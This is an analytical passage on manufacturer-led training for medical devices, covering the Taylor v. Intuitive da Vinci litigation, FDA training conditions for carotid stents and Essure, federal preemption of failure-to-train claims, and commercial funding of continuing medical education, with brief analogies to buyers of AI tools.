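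A small difference in the number of supervised cases may have mattered a great deal to Taylor, who was Bildsten's third da Vinci patient. If Tacoma General and Swedish already had the rules in 2008 that witnesses described at the trial, either hospital would still have required supervision for Bildsten's third case. An experienced colleague might have turned Taylor down, or told Bildsten to abandon the robot after one hour instead of several. The colleague might also have done neither, since supervision is partly meant to let the learner decide.

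Intuitive asked for at least two proctored cases but let each hospital choose its own number, and Harrison also chose two. A buyer without a better source is likely to treat the seller's minimum as an expert opinion on how much training is enough. The hospital with the AI triage assistant would be in the same position if the seller told it that ninety minutes of training was enough for its nurses.

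### Sales staff and the hospitals' standards

In principle, hospitals decide when a surgeon is ready. Lawyers for Taylor's estate gave the New York Times internal Intuitive emails suggesting that the company's sales staff tried to influence that decision. The emails Rabin quotes date from 2009 to 2011, after Taylor's operation, so they can't show that anyone pressed Harrison to go easy on Bildsten. Bildsten denied at trial that Intuitive had ever pressured him to do robotic surgery.

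The clearest example comes from Billings, where a sales representative told the hospital in December 2009 that its requirement of five supervised operations was "on the high side" and could have "unintended consequences". Hospital officials replied that they would review the number and most likely lower it to three. In May 2011 a regional sales manager complained that surgeons in his area had used the robot only five times, when the target was 36 operations by the end of June. He told his staff not to let supervision or credentialing "get in our way".

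Other emails concern the choice of patients. The sales team's pay depended partly on a quarterly quota of operations, and in June 2010 a sales director urged staff to search surgeons' schedules for cases they could move forward by a few days to meet the quota. In August 2010 another director told his team to challenge surgeons whenever they saw an operation planned without the robot. In March 2011 a representative reported visiting a gynaecological surgeon in Utah who had trained on the robot a year earlier and then stopped using it, and who agreed to do the next two cases with the da Vinci. As Rabin describes it, the email is about getting the robot back into use, although a surgeon who has hardly used one for months probably needs a refresher course.

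Intuitive denied any part in deciding who was qualified. "We do not make recommendations," its spokeswoman, Angela Wonson, told Rabin. In an undated notice about its training, the company says that it teaches only the use of the machine and is "in no way responsible" for credentialing or for training in surgical technique. It says the supervising surgeons are independent contractors and that it only puts them in touch with the hospital.

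This denial is hard to believe as it stands, because the representative in Billings plainly made a recommendation. According to Melnick, Intuitive also recommended a stricter standard to hospitals, that da Vinci surgeons first meet basic and advanced requirements in keyhole surgery. Perhaps Wonson was describing a policy that some sales staff ignored. Even so, the policy made little difference to the hospital in Billings, because the person who knew most about the robot was advising it to lower its standard.

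Several sales representatives defended themselves in depositions by saying that surgeons have to use the robot often to improve and to keep their skills. That is true, and it is the best argument for what the representatives did. A surgeon who uses the da Vinci five times a year will never improve much, so the company's interest in more operations partly coincides with patients' interest in having a practised surgeon.

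But the argument doesn't support asking for fewer supervised operations, because these are practice too, and Intuitive sells the same instruments for them. A long supervision requirement slows the company's sales. A busy surgeon has to find dates that suit an experienced colleague, somebody has to pay that colleague, and after repeated postponements the surgeon may go back to open surgery. The sales staff were pushing to reduce the part of training that most slowed the robot's adoption. It was also the only part in which someone else could stop a beginner from making a bad decision during an operation on a patient.

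The Billings exchange also shows a risk of dividing control of a course. A buyer that sets the required hours itself, as the hospital with the triage assistant could, is still not independent if it relies on the seller for information. Billings had the power to require five operations, but it seems to have been ready to accept three after an email from a salesperson. Nothing in Rabin's account suggests that anybody showed the hospital data comparing how surgeons performed after three operations and after five.

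Representatives also attended operations and, according to depositions, gave technical advice to newly trained surgeons who were having trouble with the robot. This can be valuable, since a person who has seen hundreds of operations may spot a badly placed arm at once. In some of these cases, however, good advice would be to stop using the robot, and the representative may have a quota to fill and works for a company that wants the robot used.

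### The jury's verdict and the appeals

Taylor sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner and practice, the hospital and Intuitive. His widow, Josette Taylor, continued the case after his death. The doctors and the hospital settled before trial, and the judge dismissed most of the claims against Intuitive. The jury had to decide only whether the company had given adequate warnings, as Washington's product liability law requires. The family asked for $8.45 million, according to Design World's *Court says da Vinci manufacturer is obligated to warn hospitals about risks*.

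Intuitive won, with ten of the twelve jurors concluding that it had not been negligent in warning and training Bildsten. But the judge had told them that the company had to warn only Bildsten, so they never considered whether Harrison had received enough information to decide how many supervised operations Bildsten needed.

The judge's instruction relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, a legal rule for drugs and devices that patients can get only through a doctor. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product could injure. Under the doctrine, it fulfils its duty to the patient by warning the doctor, who knows the product and the patient and can explain the risks. The rule makes sense for patients because they can do little with a surgical manual. Josette Taylor's lawyers argued that the doctrine didn't excuse the company from also warning the hospital.

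The Court of Appeals rejected this two to one in 2015. Melnick compared the hospital to a pharmacist, who dispenses medicine without examining the patient and, under an earlier state ruling, does not have to repeat the doctor's warnings. Harrison had made the robot available and credentialed Bildsten but played no part in choosing robotic surgery for Taylor. On this view, Bildsten had received the warnings and was the only person who could weigh them against the facts about Taylor.

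The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three in February 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). Owens wrote that a doctor stands between the manufacturer and the patient, but not between the manufacturer and the hospital. The law requires a manufacturer to supply adequate warnings "with the product", and Harrison had bought the product. Hospitals in Washington also have their own duty to make sure that their doctors are competent, which they can't fulfil for a robot whose risks they don't know. Intuitive's lawyer had stressed during the case that Harrison had to judge Bildsten's competence for itself. Owens used this against the company, because a hospital needs information to do that. She added that an aircraft manufacturer gives its manual to the airline as well as to the pilots.

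I find the Supreme Court's reasoning more convincing than the pharmacist comparison.

Harrison decided that Bildsten could operate alone after two cases, whereas a pharmacist doesn't decide which doctors may prescribe a drug. The hospital made this decision, which affected every patient he would treat with the robot, without examining any of them.

The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. It also made such claims easier to win by applying strict liability to the warnings, so an injured patient has to show that the warnings were inadequate but not that the company was careless. In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, Eric Miller (2017), a lawyer who leads an appeals practice in Seattle, called the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law.

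Intuitive's more practical objection was that it had delivered the robot to Harrison with a user manual that included warnings, as its spokesman told Perriello (2017) in *Washington Supreme Court deals a blow to Intuitive Surgical*. If a manual is enough, the ruling requires little more than Intuitive says it already did. The Taylors' lawyer, Rick Friedman, replied that the real dangers "are not contained in the manual".

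The value of the ruling depends on this disagreement. A warning against operating on very heavy patients helps a surgeon choose whom to treat. A hospital deciding whether to require two supervised operations or five needs to know how often a surgeon's third operation goes wrong, and how much less often the thirtieth does. A manufacturer could give the surgeon and the hospital the same manual and still leave the hospital with no basis for its decision.

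Justice Madsen's dissent was narrower than the 6–3 vote suggests. She agreed with the majority about strict liability and that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, Harrison. But in her view the company owed that warning to Harrison, so only Harrison could sue over it. She thought the Taylors, who had already settled with the hospital over its credentialing, could not recover from Intuitive for the same failure. Her position is legally coherent, but it would probably leave the duty with little force, because a hospital could enforce it only by arguing in public that it had let a surgeon operate without knowing the risks.

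The Washington State Hospital Association also took Intuitive's side, arguing that a hospital is not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. The duty it opposed gives hospitals more information, but a hospital that ignores a detailed warning is also easier to sue. Organisations that deploy AI may be similarly reluctant to receive a frank list of a model's failures.

The Supreme Court did not rule on whether a manufacturer has a duty to train. The Taylors had argued for such a duty in the trial court but did not raise it on their final appeal, although Intuitive argued against it for several pages of its brief. The decision requires a manufacturer in Washington to tell a hospital about a device's dangers, but not to teach anyone how to avoid them. It leaves open whether one day and ten questions were enough training.

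The court also allowed the jury at a new trial to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a "superseding cause", a later act that breaks the link between a company's fault and an injury. The evidence for this was that he had ignored specific warnings. Intuitive could therefore use its own training to shift blame to the surgeon, as a seller could use the triage nurse's certificate.

Lawsuits are also an unreliable way to find out whether training works. An Intuitive representative who had worked with Harrison testified at the trial that the hospital's robot programme had been very successful apart from Taylor's case. The Taylors' lawyers tried to rebut this with a list of 233 robotic operations at the hospital and notes on their complications. The judge excluded the list because the jurors had no expert to tell them which complications were serious or which operations were comparable. The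 judge also told the jurors to disregard the representative's claim. Both decisions were reasonable for a trial, but they meant that the court never examined how the hospital's other patients had fared.

Settlements can keep even more information from the public. LexisNexis' *Zarick v. Intuitive Surgical Inc., et al* (2016) records that Intuitive settled a $30 million suit during the trial, on confidential terms, with a woman who claimed that a defective robot had severely injured her during a hysterectomy. The public learned about the emails on credentialing only because the Taylors' lawyers passed them to a newspaper.

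### Alternatives to the manufacturer's course

Surgeons have since developed courses that don't depend on a single company's syllabus. The best established is Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery, a curriculum for beginners from any surgical specialty. It combines lessons with practice on a simulator, where surgeons learn to control the console, steer the camera, handle the instruments and use the clutch, which lets them reposition their hands without moving the robot's arms. Surgeons finish the course by reaching a set level of performance instead of completing a set number of hours.

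Harris and colleagues report evidence for the curriculum's content validity and construct validity. Content validity means that the course covers the skills it should, usually as judged by experts. Construct validity means that the test measures the skill it claims to measure, so that experienced robotic surgeons, for example, score better than beginners. Unlike a ten-question quiz, the test requires surgeons to demonstrate the skill, but they do so on a simulator, and a good score doesn't guarantee good results with patients.

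The curriculum might have shown whether Bildsten could handle the camera well enough to work alone. It would not have stopped him from choosing Taylor as a patient, because basic skills with a robot have little to do with selecting patients. Harris and colleagues therefore propose longer training, in which surgeons move from the simulator to parts of real operations and then to whole operations, with a mentor and an assessment at each stage. European urology already has such a course, which its developers have tested in clinical practice.

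The robots could make the assessments more objective, because they record how a surgeon moves the instruments. A hospital could compare a beginner's recordings with those of experts before deciding whether to end supervision. This would be a better basis for the decision than a count of operations or the surgeon's own feeling that the first two had gone well. The hospital would need access to the recordings and a standard set by someone other than the manufacturer.

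Despite these alternatives, company-led certification still dominates surgeons' early experience of robots in many institutions, according to Harris and colleagues. They warn that it creates potential conflicts of interest, often without independent oversight. They don't say how many institutions this applies to, and their review is partly an argument for a new system, so a survey of hospitals would be stronger evidence. But they give plausible reasons for the slow progress. Hospitals have too few robots and too little time for teaching, several companies now sell machines with different controls, and general surgeons have no universally accepted curriculum.

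Under the proposal, surgeons would learn the common skills in a course that applies to any robot, and manufacturers would teach the workings of their own machines alongside it, with an assessment. Hospitals would then credential surgeons against a shared standard, so manufacturers would no longer influence the decision about when a surgeon is ready to work alone.

The change would matter most for senior surgeons. Harris and colleagues find that company-led certification is especially common among them. Trainees usually already have a teaching hospital and a supervisor, but a surgeon who takes up the robot in mid-career, as Bildsten did, may have only the manufacturer's course and whatever training the hospital decides to add.

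## Training that regulators require device makers to give

The FDA couldn't hold Intuitive to its original training plan because it had only cleared the da Vinci. It has more power over devices in Class III, the highest of its three risk classes, which normally need full approval. Judge Padova (2016) explains in *McLaughlin v. Bayer Corporation, et al*, a ruling on the contraceptive implant Essure, that the FDA's conditions for approval can include limits on sale, training requirements in the label and further studies. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to change the label or anything else that affects safety. If the label requires doctors to complete a course and some supervised cases, the manufacturer needs permission to drop either requirement.

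A further study can show whether the training works. The FDA ordered one for a stent used in the neck and another for Essure. The stent study provides some of the best evidence that a seller's course can prepare doctors well.

### A stent course with good results

The carotid arteries carry blood through the neck to the brain. When one becomes narrow, a doctor can widen it with a stent, a small mesh tube, but loose debris may travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Cordis, a device company, made a stent and a filter to catch the debris. In a trial called SAPPHIRE, highly experienced doctors got good results with them in patients for whom surgery was risky. The FDA made its approval conditional on a study of how less experienced doctors would do.

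Cordis sponsored this study itself, according to the registry entry, *Carotid Artery Stenting With Emboli Protection Surveillance-Post-Marketing Study (CASES-PMS)*. Healio's *CASES-PMS* (2010) reported that the study covered 1,492 patients at 73 sites between August 2003 and October 2005. Doctors could take part if they had earlier experience with the filter or completed a formal training programme.

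The main measure was the share of patients who died or had a stroke or heart attack within 30 days. *Carotid artery stenting with emboli protection surveillance study* (2007) reported the first results, a rate of 5.0% against a benchmark of 6.3% taken from SAPPHIRE. The upper end of the margin of error (3.9% to 6.2%) was just below the benchmark. After a year the rate had risen to 12.5%, which the researchers attributed largely to the patients' advanced heart and artery disease. The rate of strokes on the treated side after the first month was 5.4%, close to SAPPHIRE's 4.9%.

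These are patient outcomes, the highest of Kirkpatrick's four levels. But CASES-PMS was a single-arm study, as Endovascular Today's *One-Year Outcomes in CASES-PMS Support CAS With Embolic Protection* (2010) noted, so it had no control group of untrained beginners. Patients did about equally well whether or not their doctor had taken the programme. The programme may have raised beginners to the level of the experienced doctors who skipped it, or the beginners may already have been good at similar procedures and learned little from Cordis.

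A comparison with untrained beginners would settle the question, but no hospital should let an untrained beginner work on an artery to the brain. The researchers could instead have randomly assigned beginners to Cordis's course or to a longer one run by a medical society. Hospitals would then have learned whether the company's course was long enough, which is more useful to know.

In ordinary practice, patients did worse when their doctors were new to carotid stenting. Vascular News' *Receiving carotid artery stent from lesser experienced physicians* described a study of 24,701 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, who received carotid stents between 2005 and 2007. Of the 2,339 doctors who treated them, 1,792 were new to the procedure. Among patients in a new doctor's first 11 cases, 2.3% died within 30 days, compared with 1.4% of later patients, according to Medical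 Xpress (2011).

The study used insurance records, which don't show what course each doctor had taken, so we can't tell from it whether Cordis's training failed. But Medicare already had rules on training by then. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed in its *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* to pay for these stents only at hospitals that met its standards, including standards for training doctors. It based these standards partly on statements by professional societies. *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* dates Medicare's competence rules to 2005 and notes that they were looser than those of the major trials, which often required supervised cases before a doctor could enrol patients.

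Support from a manufacturer may also end too early. According to Patient Care, beginners using a different stent, the Acculink, took a two-day course with a simulator, and the manufacturer then supported their first three cases. An expert supervisor was also available. The Medicare researchers grouped the first 11 cases together, so their figures don't show when the extra risk ended. Still, a hospital would have good reason to ask why the support stopped at three.

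### The training behind Essure

Essure was a permanent contraceptive made of two small metal coils. A doctor placed one in each fallopian tube, going through the womb with a thin camera called a hysteroscope. Tissue then grew around the coils and blocked the tubes. Conceptus developed Essure and merged with Bayer in 2013. By then, doctors worldwide had performed more than 750,000 Essure procedures, according to the FDA's *Review of the Essure System for Hysteroscopic Sterilization* (2015).

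In July 2002 the FDA's outside advisers recommended approving Essure by eight votes to none, with one abstention, on condition that doctors complete the training before using the device. The FDA approved it that November and required the label to specify the training. *McLaughlin v. Bayer, Corp. et al* (Padova, 2017), a later ruling in the same litigation, quotes the training manual. Doctors had to take a course, practise on a simulator and perform their first procedures under observation until they were competent, which was "typically expected to be achieved in 5 cases". A company representative then filled in a training record and added the doctor to a list.

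This was a better standard than Intuitive's minimum of two supervised operations, because a slow learner was supposed to continue past five. But the company also chose the observers who judged competence, and it gained a customer every time a doctor passed.

The FDA also ordered Conceptus to study newly trained doctors. The plan was for 40 doctors to treat 20 women each, 800 in total, but the FDA accepted results from 514. According to the FDA's *Essure Summary of Study Results*, doctors placed both coils at the first attempt in 458 of 476 women (96.2%), which the FDA considered no different from the rate for experienced doctors. This calculation left out 38 women. In a letter accepting the study, the FDA (2005) told Conceptus to state on the label how many women it had excluded and why.

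Conceptus's report, which the FDA released with the letter, shows two larger limitations. The doctors contributed cases only after they had finished their supervised procedures, and nobody followed the patients afterwards, except to find out why some placements had failed. The study therefore showed that doctors who completed the training could usually place the coils correctly, but not whether Conceptus made other doctors complete it or whether the coils stayed in place.

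The FDA's 2015 review includes better evidence that the company's teaching helped. French researchers studied 498 surgeons and found that they improved faster over their second and third placements when an instructor from Conceptus was in the room. The researchers didn't assign instructors at random, so keener surgeons may have asked for more help. Surgeons with the most hysteroscope experience also failed less often at their first placement, 4.7% of the time compared with 16.3% for those with the least.

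### What the Essure plaintiffs said Bayer skipped

Five women sued Bayer after their Essure coils moved into the uterus, rectum or colon. Four needed hysterectomies. The fifth had her fallopian tubes removed and gave birth to a baby with birth defects. The women alleged that Bayer had supplied hysteroscopes to unqualified doctors to win market share, and had required doctors to buy two Essure kits a month whether or not they used them. If so, doctors with unused kits had a financial reason to recommend the implant, even while they were still learning to place it.

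Padova dismissed their claim of negligent training in 2016 because they hadn't explained how the training departed from what the FDA had approved. He let them try again, and they listed six things that Bayer had failed to ensure. In 2017 he allowed three to go forward:

| Bayer allegedly failed to ensure that doctors | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Completed five supervised procedures | Could proceed |
| Read and understood the training manual | Could proceed |
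| Completed the simulator training | Could proceed |
| Were skilled with a hysteroscope before the course | Barred |
| Monitored patients through recovery | Barred |
| Were certified as meeting all these requirements | Barred |

Federal law bars claims that would add to the FDA's requirements for an approved device. Bayer argued that this rule barred the last three items in the table, and Padova agreed because the women couldn't point to a federal requirement behind any of them. The instructions restricted Essure to "knowledgeable hysteroscopists", but he read this as a warning to doctors, not an order for Bayer to check their skills. The manual told doctors to see patients again after three months, but Bayer didn't have to make sure they did. Bayer's only argument against the first three items was that the women hadn't properly explained how poor training caused their injuries, and Padova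 found their explanation plausible enough for the case to continue.

This is a reasonable reading of the documents, but it left Bayer with no duty to check whether doctors were skilled with a hysteroscope or whether women came back for the three-month visit. The French figures suggest that a doctor's skill with a hysteroscope made a large difference to the first placement. Women couldn't rely on Essure until a test at the three-month visit had confirmed that the coils were in place. In the studies that the FDA reviewed, the share of women who had this test ranged from 28.8% to 100%. Insurance was one reason the share varied. In one study it rose from 71.1% to 87.3% after the staff hired a nurse to schedule and track the appointments, an improvement that a longer course for doctors probably wouldn't have achieved.

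Padova's 2017 ruling allowed the three claims to continue but did not find that Bayer had skipped any training. Yeary (2017), a lawyer who writes from the manufacturers' side, objected that the women could have asked their doctors before suing whether they had completed five supervised cases, understood the manual and finished the simulator training. If a doctor had done all three, she argued, the claim was over. She has a point, since the company was supposed to keep a record of each doctor's training. The FDA could have required Conceptus, and later Bayer, to send it a sample of these records every year, so that patients didn't have to discover gaps through a lawsuit.

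In June 2020 a federal judge in New York dismissed similar training claims by other Essure patients because they hadn't plausibly alleged a breach of any training requirement that the FDA had approved, according to HarrisMartin's *N.Y. Federal Judge Dismisses Multi-Plaintiff Essure Case; Appeal Filed* (2020). By then Essure was off the market. The FDA had restricted its sale in 2018, and doctors were supposed to return all unused units to Bayer by the end of 2019, according to the FDA's *Information for Patients and Health Care Providers*. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the training was bad, because some women reported pain or reactions to the nickel in the coils, which even a perfectly trained doctor might not have prevented.

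### How FDA approval can block a lawsuit

Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law, stopped half of the Essure training claims. In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court applied this ban to injury lawsuits over approved devices. A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim, which seeks damages for conduct that also broke a federal requirement.

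An earlier Supreme Court decision, *Buckman* (2001), makes this harder because it held that only the federal government can enforce the FDA's rules as such. The patient must therefore show both that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and that its conduct would have been wrongful under state law even without that requirement. Lawyers call the room these two rules leave for a lawsuit a "narrow gap".

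Federal law usually preempts claims that a device maker failed to train doctors. In *Gomez v. St. Jude*, a patient argued that the manufacturer had failed to train a doctor to use its Angio-Seal device. Maguire (2016) reports in *"Failure to Train" Not a Basis for Suing Medtech Firms* that the claim was preempted because the FDA had specifically reviewed the company's label and training materials. Ashley Glennen sued Allergan over complications from its Lap-Band, a device that restricts how much a severely obese person can eat. She argued that her surgeon's mistakes showed that Allergan's training was inadequate, but she didn't dispute that the company had provided the training the FDA required.

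*Federal law preempts claim that medical device manufacturer negligently trained physicians* (Horvitz & Levy, 2026) explains the two grounds on which a California appeals court rejected Glennen's claim in 2016. First, requiring better training would have added to the FDA's requirements. Second, the claim depended entirely on the FDA's order to train doctors. State law gave manufacturers no general duty to do so, and Allergan hadn't taken on the training voluntarily, since the FDA had made it a condition of approval.

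Maguire, who defends manufacturers, thinks Glennen might have done better by alleging that Allergan skipped the required training. Even that claim would be doubtful in California under the court's second ground, because the duty to provide the course would still have come only from the FDA. Padova took the opposite view under Pennsylvania law. He held that a company that trains doctors must do so with reasonable care, because their patients depend on it, and he didn't accept the FDA's training requirement as an excuse for Bayer. His view makes more sense, because bad training endangers patients whether or not the FDA required it.

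A serious argument for preemption is that a jury sees one badly injured patient, while the FDA has to consider everyone who might benefit from the device. If juries in 50 states could each demand a different amount of training, manufacturers might offer the device to fewer doctors, and some patients would go without it.

But this argument depends on the FDA having examined the training closely and continuing to. The main check on Essure's original training was a study that included only doctors who had completed it, and the study didn't follow their patients. The FDA can withdraw an approval if the manufacturer breaks its conditions, but patients can't force it to. The Essure plaintiffs argued that the approval had lapsed automatically when the company broke the conditions, but Padova rejected this.

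The FDA couldn't require Intuitive to train surgeons, but Taylor's family could sue the company over its warnings. With an approved device, the FDA can require a training course, but patients can rarely sue on the grounds that the course was too short or too easy. Courts continue to protect approved devices from lawsuits. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in New York recommended dismissing most of the state-law claims over a cochlear implant, according to Faegre Drinker's *NY Federal Court Ruling Strengthens FDA Preemption for Class III Device Manufacturers* (2025).

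### When company staff help during an operation

Patients have also tried an older legal idea, the voluntary undertaking. Someone who had no duty to help another person can acquire one by starting to help. A company that offers a service it should know is necessary to protect patients may be liable if it performs the service carelessly and a patient is hurt. The patient must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the company had taken over someone else's duty to the patient, or that somebody relied on the company's help.

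Courts in at least 35 states have adopted or relied on this rule in some setting, according to *The Medical Device Manufacturer's Alleged "Duty to Instruct or Train"* (Lavelle and Gorbey, 2014), an article for lawyers who defend manufacturers. The rule could apply to a course, but many of the cases concern company staff who advised a surgeon during an operation. Faegre Drinker's *California Appellate Court Upholds Federal Preemption of Negligent Undertaking Claim* and a blog post by the lawyer Eric Hudson describe two more recent cases.

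| Case | What the company's staff allegedly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kennedy v. Medtronic* (Illinois, 2006) | Tested a pacemaker wire that the doctor had put in the wrong chamber of the heart | The company had no duty over where the wire went |
| *Zappola v. Stryker Leibinger* (Ohio, 2006) | Recommended a skull-repair product for a hole nearly twice the maximum size | The company had a duty to inform the surgeon properly |
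| *Medtronic v. Malander* (Indiana, 2013) | Told a surgeon that a heart wire seemed fine, contrary to the company's own guidance | The claim could continue |
| *Regwan v. Abbott* (California, 2023) | Let a bag of saline run dry during a heart procedure | Preempted |
| *Miller v. Rush* (federal court in Illinois, 2026) | Set up the tool for inserting a spinal implant incorrectly | Preempted against the manufacturer, but not against two sales representatives |

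In the older cases, companies usually won if their staff had only answered the doctor's questions, but did worse if the staff had contradicted the company's own instructions. The distinction is sensible because a surgeon who hears from the manufacturer's representative that a product is suitable has little reason to look up the maximum size.

The recent rulings are harder to defend. Regwan's lawyers called the representative's work a voluntary undertaking, but the court treated the claim as a failure to warn, which federal law barred. In *Miller* the patient also alleged that the sales representatives were inadequately trained. The court let that claim proceed at this early stage, so the two representatives may be held liable for their poor training while the manufacturer is not.

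Lavelle and Gorbey compare the voluntary undertaking rule to the saying "no good deed goes unpunished". A company that offers no help takes on no duty, so the rule could lead some manufacturers to withhold their experts' help. But the rule requires only reasonable care, and manufacturers also have business reasons to offer courses and technical support for expensive products, so few would stop offering them because of the rule.

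### Who should decide that a doctor is competent

Manufacturers argue that doctors and hospitals, not sellers, should judge whether a doctor is competent. The court in *Kennedy* agreed. It thought it "unreasonable, and potentially harmful" to expect a company's representative to stop an operation because she believed the doctor was unqualified. The court in *Sons v. Medtronic* held that a device manufacturer "is not responsible for the practice of medicine".

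This argument is right about the operating room. A representative may have no medical training, doesn't know the patient's history and may have a sales quota, as Intuitive's representatives did. A company that could disqualify doctors might also be tempted to use that power against doctors who preferred a competitor's product. A hospital can review a doctor's whole record and withdraw permission without losing a sale.

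The argument is much weaker for a company that already decides who has passed its course. Bayer's representatives said its training included signing off on a doctor's capability, and according to the plaintiffs, Bayer told women that doctors "must be signed-off" before performing the procedure. A woman who read that would reasonably think somebody had checked her doctor. It isn't fair for the company to reassure patients with the sign-off and then treat the doctor's competence as entirely someone else's concern.

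Doctors could often place Essure in their own offices, where there might be no hospital committee to decide whether they were ready. The company's list may then have been the only outside check. It would be better to make the manufacturer responsible for whether each doctor had completed the required training, and let a hospital or medical society judge competence. For doctors who work outside hospitals, an insurer could refuse to pay until a hospital or medical society had approved them, much as Medicare used payment to set standards for carotid stents.

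## Medical courses funded by drug and device companies

Intuitive and Conceptus taught doctors to use the companies' products. Drug and device companies also pay for courses that others run, much as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the teachers' union's academy. In the United States, drug and device companies have for decades helped to pay for continuing medical education (CME), the courses that most qualified doctors must take to renew their licences.

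Researchers have studied whether the courses favour the companies that fund them. Almost no doctors report bias when asked just after taking a course, but researchers who analyse what the courses say usually find some.

### How the money reaches a course

The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits organisations that run courses, such as medical schools, hospitals, professional societies and education companies. A drug company can't get this accreditation. Instead it gives an accredited organisation a grant, and the organisation plans the course and chooses the speakers. Companies also buy advertising and rent exhibition stands at medical conferences. Separately, they may pay some of the speakers for consulting or research.

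Grants to nationally accredited organisations rose from $302 million in 1998 to $1.21 billion in 2007, according to ACCME's report for 2011. The table also includes the smaller organisations that state medical societies accredit, and its later figures come from ACCME (2026).

| Year | Total CME income | Company grants | Grants as a share of income | Grants, advertising and exhibits as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
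| 2007 | $2.69 billion | $1.25 billion | 47% | 57% |
| 2011 | $2.35 billion | $0.75 billion | 32% | 45% |
| 2015 | $2.46 billion | $0.69 billion | 28% | 44% |
| 2020 | $2.24 billion | $0.72 billion | 32% | 42% |
| 2025 | $3.85 billion | $0.84 billion | 22% | 44% |

A small part of the fall after 2007 is due to an accounting change in 2011, when organisations stopped counting the value of equipment, rooms and other non-cash help from companies. But grants had already dropped to $846 million in 2010, under the old rules. They reached a low of $659 million in 2013, according to the trade magazine MM+M, and then recovered.

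Unlike the share from grants alone, the combined share in the table's last column has hardly changed since 2011, because income from advertising and exhibits has nearly tripled. Some exhibitors presumably sell things other than drugs and devices, so the column overstates the companies' share. *Commercial funding of accredited continuing medical education* (Tabas and Baron, 2012) nevertheless counted both kinds of income as company funding. Renting an exhibition stand probably gives a company less influence over a lecture than paying for the lecture with a grant, but a society that depends on income from stands still has a reason to keep exhibitors happy.

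Grants paid for only 7% of courses in 2025, but those courses drew 22% of doctors' attendances. Education companies received 80% of the grant money. *Medical Education Services Suppliers*, an older study by Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes company funding, found that drug manufacturers made up 76% of the clients of the average firm of this type. Such a firm knows which courses won grants last year and can propose similar ones without instructions from a drug company.

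### What doctors notice

In *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education* (2010), Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues analysed evaluation forms from 213 live courses that one university ran between 2005 and 2007. At the median course, 97% of respondents said the course was free of commercial bias. Companies paid at least half the costs of 46 courses and nothing towards 73, and the researchers found no link between a course's funding and the bias respondents reported.

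The Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group, got almost the same result from 346 courses and other activities. Participants judged the activity free of bias 98% of the time when no company had paid, 98.5% when one had and 98.3% when several had, according to *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference*, a post on Policy and Medicine, a blog that favours company funding. *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians* (Ellison, Hennekens and colleagues, 2009) also found that doctors rarely reported bias in their evaluation forms after online courses.

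These surveys have some ordinary weaknesses. Only 56% of attendees returned the form in Steinman's study. Policy and Medicine's *UCSF Study Shows Absence of Bias in Commercially Supported CME* (2010) reports that the university had also screened the courses beforehand and rejected proposals that had a single company sponsor or were free to attend. The riskiest courses may therefore never have reached an audience. However, the Cleveland Clinic included 79 activities with a single sponsor, which weakens this objection.

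More fundamentally, nobody tested whether the audience could recognise bias. The Cleveland Clinic's participants gave nearly identical answers whether or not companies had paid for a course. That could mean the courses were equally fair, or that the participants couldn't tell the difference. A researcher could find out by giving half an audience the full talk and the other half a version that omits the drug's most serious side effect, then asking everyone the usual question about bias. If 97% of both halves saw no bias, the question would be useless for detecting it.

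Doctors are much more suspicious of company money in general. Tabas, Boscardin and colleagues (2011), in *Clinician attitudes about commercial support of continuing medical education*, surveyed people attending one-day courses in five cities. Krupa (2011), in *Industry-supported CME offers potential for bias, study says*, reported that nearly 90% of the 770 who answered thought company funding created a potential for bias. Perhaps they chose good courses for themselves, or safeguards usually keep a potential bias from becoming a real one. They may also have found it easier to suspect bias in courses in general than to see it in the one they had just attended.

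### What the courses contain

Marjorie Bowman's *The Impact of Drug Company Funding* (1986) compared two courses on calcium channel blockers, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs, each funded by a different manufacturer. The sponsor's drug received 31% of drug mentions in one course and 60% in the other. Both courses were more likely to describe positive effects for the sponsor's drug than for its competitors. When speakers compared drugs directly, they usually favoured the sponsor's.

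Each course favoured its own sponsor's drug. This largely rules out the explanation that one drug was better, since both courses should then have favoured it. The university also had guidelines meant to prevent this kind of bias. However, two courses from the 1980s are a tiny sample, and different speakers might have preferred different drugs without a sponsor's influence.

Newer studies have examined more courses but had nothing to compare them with. Adriane Fugh-Berman directs PharmedOut, a Georgetown University project that studies drug marketing. For *Hypoactive sexual desire disorder*, she and two colleagues searched Google in 2010 and found 14 accredited online courses about the disorder in women (Meixel, Yanchar and Fugh-Berman, 2015). The diagnosis is for people whose low sexual desire distresses them or strains their relationships. Boehringer Ingelheim had funded all 14 courses while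 it was trying to get a drug for the disorder, flibanserin, onto the US market. Twelve had at least one author with financial ties to the company.

The researchers read the modules and agreed on ten messages that the modules shared. These included claims that the disorder is common and doctors often miss it, that women may not know they are ill, that a short questionnaire can help with the diagnosis, and that it is a problem that men have drugs for sexual difficulties and women do not. One questionnaire had five yes-or-no questions that patients could answer in the waiting room. Meixel and colleagues concluded that the company was preparing doctors to want a drug they could not yet prescribe.

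*Marketing Messages in Continuing Medical Education (CME) Modules on Binge-Eating Disorder (BED)* (Jung and Fugh-Berman, 2020) repeated the exercise with 27 online modules, all funded by Shire. Shire made lisdexamfetamine, an amphetamine already sold for attention deficit disorder. In January 2015 the drug became the first approved for binge eating. Fourteen of the modules came out before the approval and 13 after it.

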